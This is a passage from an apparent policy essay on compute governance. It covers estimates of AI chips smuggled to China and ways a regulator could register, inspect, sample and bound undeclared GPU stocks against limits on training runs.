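Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total: the Supermicro prosecution, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at about 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

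The second method estimates the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first method's.

The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI's second method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

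Trade records show far less smuggling than the models estimate. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 540 H100s at Epoch AI's average price of $25,000. Either most smuggling leaves no paperwork that outsiders can find, or the models' estimates are much too high. The size of the criminal cases makes the first explanation more likely.

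### Six ways to treat a chip without a history

A regulator can accept the holder's declaration, inspect the chip before accepting the declaration, confine the chip to a monitored site, restrict its use, buy it, or wait for it to wear out.

Accepting declarations is the quickest option, and it suits large companies with orderly inventories and reputations to protect. Scher and Thiergart would begin with self-reports and physical inspections, then continuously monitor the declared chips.

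A declaration establishes who is responsible for the chip from that day on, but it doesn't show how the chip was used before. If the buyer of the A100 cluster declared it on 1 February 2027, an official investigating a training run from 2024 would still not know where the A100s were then. The entry should therefore include the note "history unknown before 1 February 2027". Otherwise a later buyer could take the lack of recorded problems as evidence that there were none.

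Even unchecked declarations have some value once there are many of them. If two companies declare the same serial number, at least one of them has a false label or a false record.

Inspecting chips before accepting declarations would stop holders from declaring chips they don't have. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if governments allow access. But inspecting every chip would take a lot of work. If a team can check 300 chips a day, it would need 69,000 working days to check 20.7 million chips, and 100 teams would need nearly three years. It makes more sense to inspect only unfamiliar holders beforehand and to check the large companies by sampling.

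Confinement works even for A100s, which can't attest. Inspectors count the chips at an approved site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart include centralising and tracking existing chips among the measures governments should start early. This might change little for a cloud company, since its chips are already in a few guarded buildings. A university with 40 A100s in a basement would have to move them to somebody else's data centre, and would reasonably object.

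A regulator could instead let the holder keep the chips but restrict the connections between groups of them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still run a chatbot, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This requires only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to monitor the cabling. Scher and Thiergart also think engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That may be optimistic, given how much heat the enclosures have to let out.

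A government could remove the chips for good by buying and destroying them, though the idea doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate. At 2,500 dollars each, all 0.9 million A100s would cost about 2.2 billion dollars. The H100s and H200s would cost about 65 billion, even at the bottom of Compute Exchange's price range for a used H100. Prices would also rise as soon as owners heard that a government was buying, and some sellers would spend the money on newer chips. A buy-back is therefore most useful for small lots of old accelerators whose holders want to get rid of them and can't find a lawful buyer.

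The regulator loses nothing by waiting, and growth in the stock reduces the share of chips that are unregistered. If a register covered every new chip and total capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, today's unregistered chips would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* likewise finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

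However, old chips don't become less powerful when new ones come out. Florida prosecutors say smugglers shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so a chip from 2020 was still worth the risk. Better algorithms also let the same hardware train more capable models. Waiting is a reasonable policy for a few untracked A100s, but not for 4.3 million H100s and H200s.

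For most holders, a dated declaration followed by sampled inspections is probably the best start. Confinement or limits on connections make sense for large lots whose origin the holders can't explain.

### How an amnesty changes the decision to declare

Someone who suspects that their H100s were smuggled has a good reason to keep quiet, because a declaration could cost them the chips and lead to a prosecution. An amnesty removes that reason. A holder who thinks only about money will declare a chip if

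$$c < p \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of declaring, *p* is the chance that the authorities will otherwise find the chip, and *L* is what the holder then loses.

If an A100 is worth 2,500 dollars and the fine is 10,000 dollars, the holder stands to lose *L* = 12,500 dollars. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the chip costs 1,250 dollars on average. Declaring it without an amnesty costs the full 12,500 dollars, so the holder hides it. With an amnesty, declaring might cost 200 dollars in paperwork and inspections, so the holder declares it. But if the chance of discovery is only 1%, hiding costs 125 dollars on average, and the holder hides the chip even with a full amnesty.

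An amnesty therefore needs credible enforcement after it ends. It should also happen only once, because holders who expect another can wait for it. It should cover only chips that holders acquired before the government announced it, since otherwise smugglers would have several months to bring in more before it closes.

The amnesty should cover possessing the chips, not smuggling them. A government could also require each holder to name the supplier and hand over any invoices, which would help investigators find the people who diverted the chips. Honest companies that kept records and turned down suspiciously cheap lots may resent it if less careful competitors go unpunished. Limits on the use or resale of amnestied chips would reduce that unfairness, but they would also discourage holders from declaring their chips.

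An American amnesty for late registration would need to do more than waive fines. Under General Prohibition Ten, a holder who knows about an export violation can't lawfully keep using the chip, so BIS would have to authorise its continued use. The amnesty would also have little effect in China, where selling these chips isn't illegal, according to Epoch AI. Reaching holders there would take an agreement with the Chinese government.

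### Checking a declared stock by sampling

Suppose the A100 cluster's new owner declares all 9,600 accelerators. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips. If *m* of the 9,600 are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{9600-m}{300}}{\binom{9600}{300}}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{300}{9600}\right)^{m}$$

The first fraction is the number of ways to pick 300 chips that are all present, divided by the number of ways to pick any 300. In the approximation, each missing chip has a 3.1% chance of being in the sample, so it has a 96.9% chance of being left out, and all *m* have to be left out.

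| Missing chips | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (three racks) | 95% | About 300 |
| 32 (one rack) | 64% | About 850 |
| 10 | 27% | About 2,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,120 |

If all 300 chips are present, the inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the declared stock is missing, but they can't rule out that somebody has taken ten. The table also assumes that the holder can't show the same chip twice. With A100s, a dishonest holder could move machines between two sites and change the labels, so inspectors should visit both sites on the same day.

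The formula doesn't account for unlisted hardware, because inspectors choose their sample from the declaration. Shavit's sampling of training chips has the same limitation. If the owner had 12,000 A100s but declared 9,600, the other 2,400 would have no chance of selection. Inspectors can also pick machines in the data hall and look them up in the declaration, which would expose undeclared chips in the same building but not in a warehouse across town.

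### Bounding the undeclared remainder

A regulator needs evidence from sources other than the holders to estimate how many accelerators are undeclared. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training could let many smaller sites work as one. The chip supply chain is much narrower and easier to monitor.

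Production figures give the basic limit:

$$\text{undeclared}\ \le\ \text{made} - \text{declared} - \text{confirmed scrapped}$$

If manufacturers reported 21 million chips, holders declared 20.2 million and recyclers confirmed 0.5 million scrapped, at most 300,000 would be undeclared. Some of those may be broken or in a landfill. Officials could use the manufacturers' serial numbers and sales files to identify the first buyers of the 300,000 and start by questioning them.

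The calculation is only as accurate as the production figure. Epoch AI's estimates are too rough for it, since a 5% error in 21 million chips is more than a million chips. Nvidia knows much more precisely how many chips it has sold. The regulator would need China's cooperation to get an accurate figure for Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei ranges too literally.

At a site officials already know about, the electricity supply also limits how many chips can run. A data centre typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, and an H100 is rated at 700 watts. A site with a 20-megawatt supply can therefore run about 14,000 H100s. If its operator has declared 10,000, it could be running at most about 4,000 more. This limit doesn't apply to chips in storage, which use no power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can reliably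 show what kind of work the chips are doing.

Inspections and insiders reveal some of what these figures miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. An inspector can learn more from a technician who has seen an undeclared data hall than from a national electricity total.

### How large a remainder a rule can tolerate

The answer depends on how much computing the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a rule forbids unapproved training runs above *T* operations. The undeclared chips can't break it within a year if their number is below

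$$R=\frac{T}{s\,u\,t}$$

where *s* is a chip's rated speed, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and *t* is the number of seconds in a year. For H100s at 40% of 989 trillion operations per second, the limits are:

| Threshold in operations | H100s needed for one year | Share of 20 million | Approximate power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.004% | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 0.04% | 11 megawatts |
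| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 0.4% | 110 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ | 800,000 | 4% | 1,100 megawatts |

A remainder of 1% of the world's stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is far too much for a limit of 10²⁵ operations but acceptable for one of 10²⁸. If undeclared, the A100 cluster, at about 3,000 H100-equivalents, could exceed 10²⁵ operations in under four months but would fall well short of 10²⁶ in a year. A high threshold also makes the other evidence more useful, because a site that draws 110 megawatts is much harder to hide than one that draws 1.1 megawatts.

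The table assumes that all the undeclared chips work together, which is usually too pessimistic. A remainder of 8,000 chips spread across 1,000 small offices is less worrying than 8,000 in one hall. Still, older unregistered hardware can add to the computing power of a declared cluster, so a regulator can't judge the remainder on its own. Scher and Thiergart would exclude very small sites from monitoring, but warn that distributed training might require monitoring sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

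They also apply the same reasoning inside a declared data centre. The operator accounts for its chip-hours, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. If an operator has 1,000 H100s and 5% of its hours are unverified, those hours are equivalent to 50 H100s, far below the 800 needed for 10²⁵ operations in a year. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, the same 5% is equivalent to 5,000, well above the 800 needed.

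Export controls need a different standard, because their purpose is partly to limit a country's total computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would make the smuggled share smaller. On either figure, an error that hardly affects the world total could change a government's view of how far behind China is.

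A government with 80,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for could probably use chip records to enforce a limit somewhat above 10²⁷ operations. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵, it would have to find 99% of those chips or rely mainly on other evidence, such as informers and inspections of the companies able to train large models.
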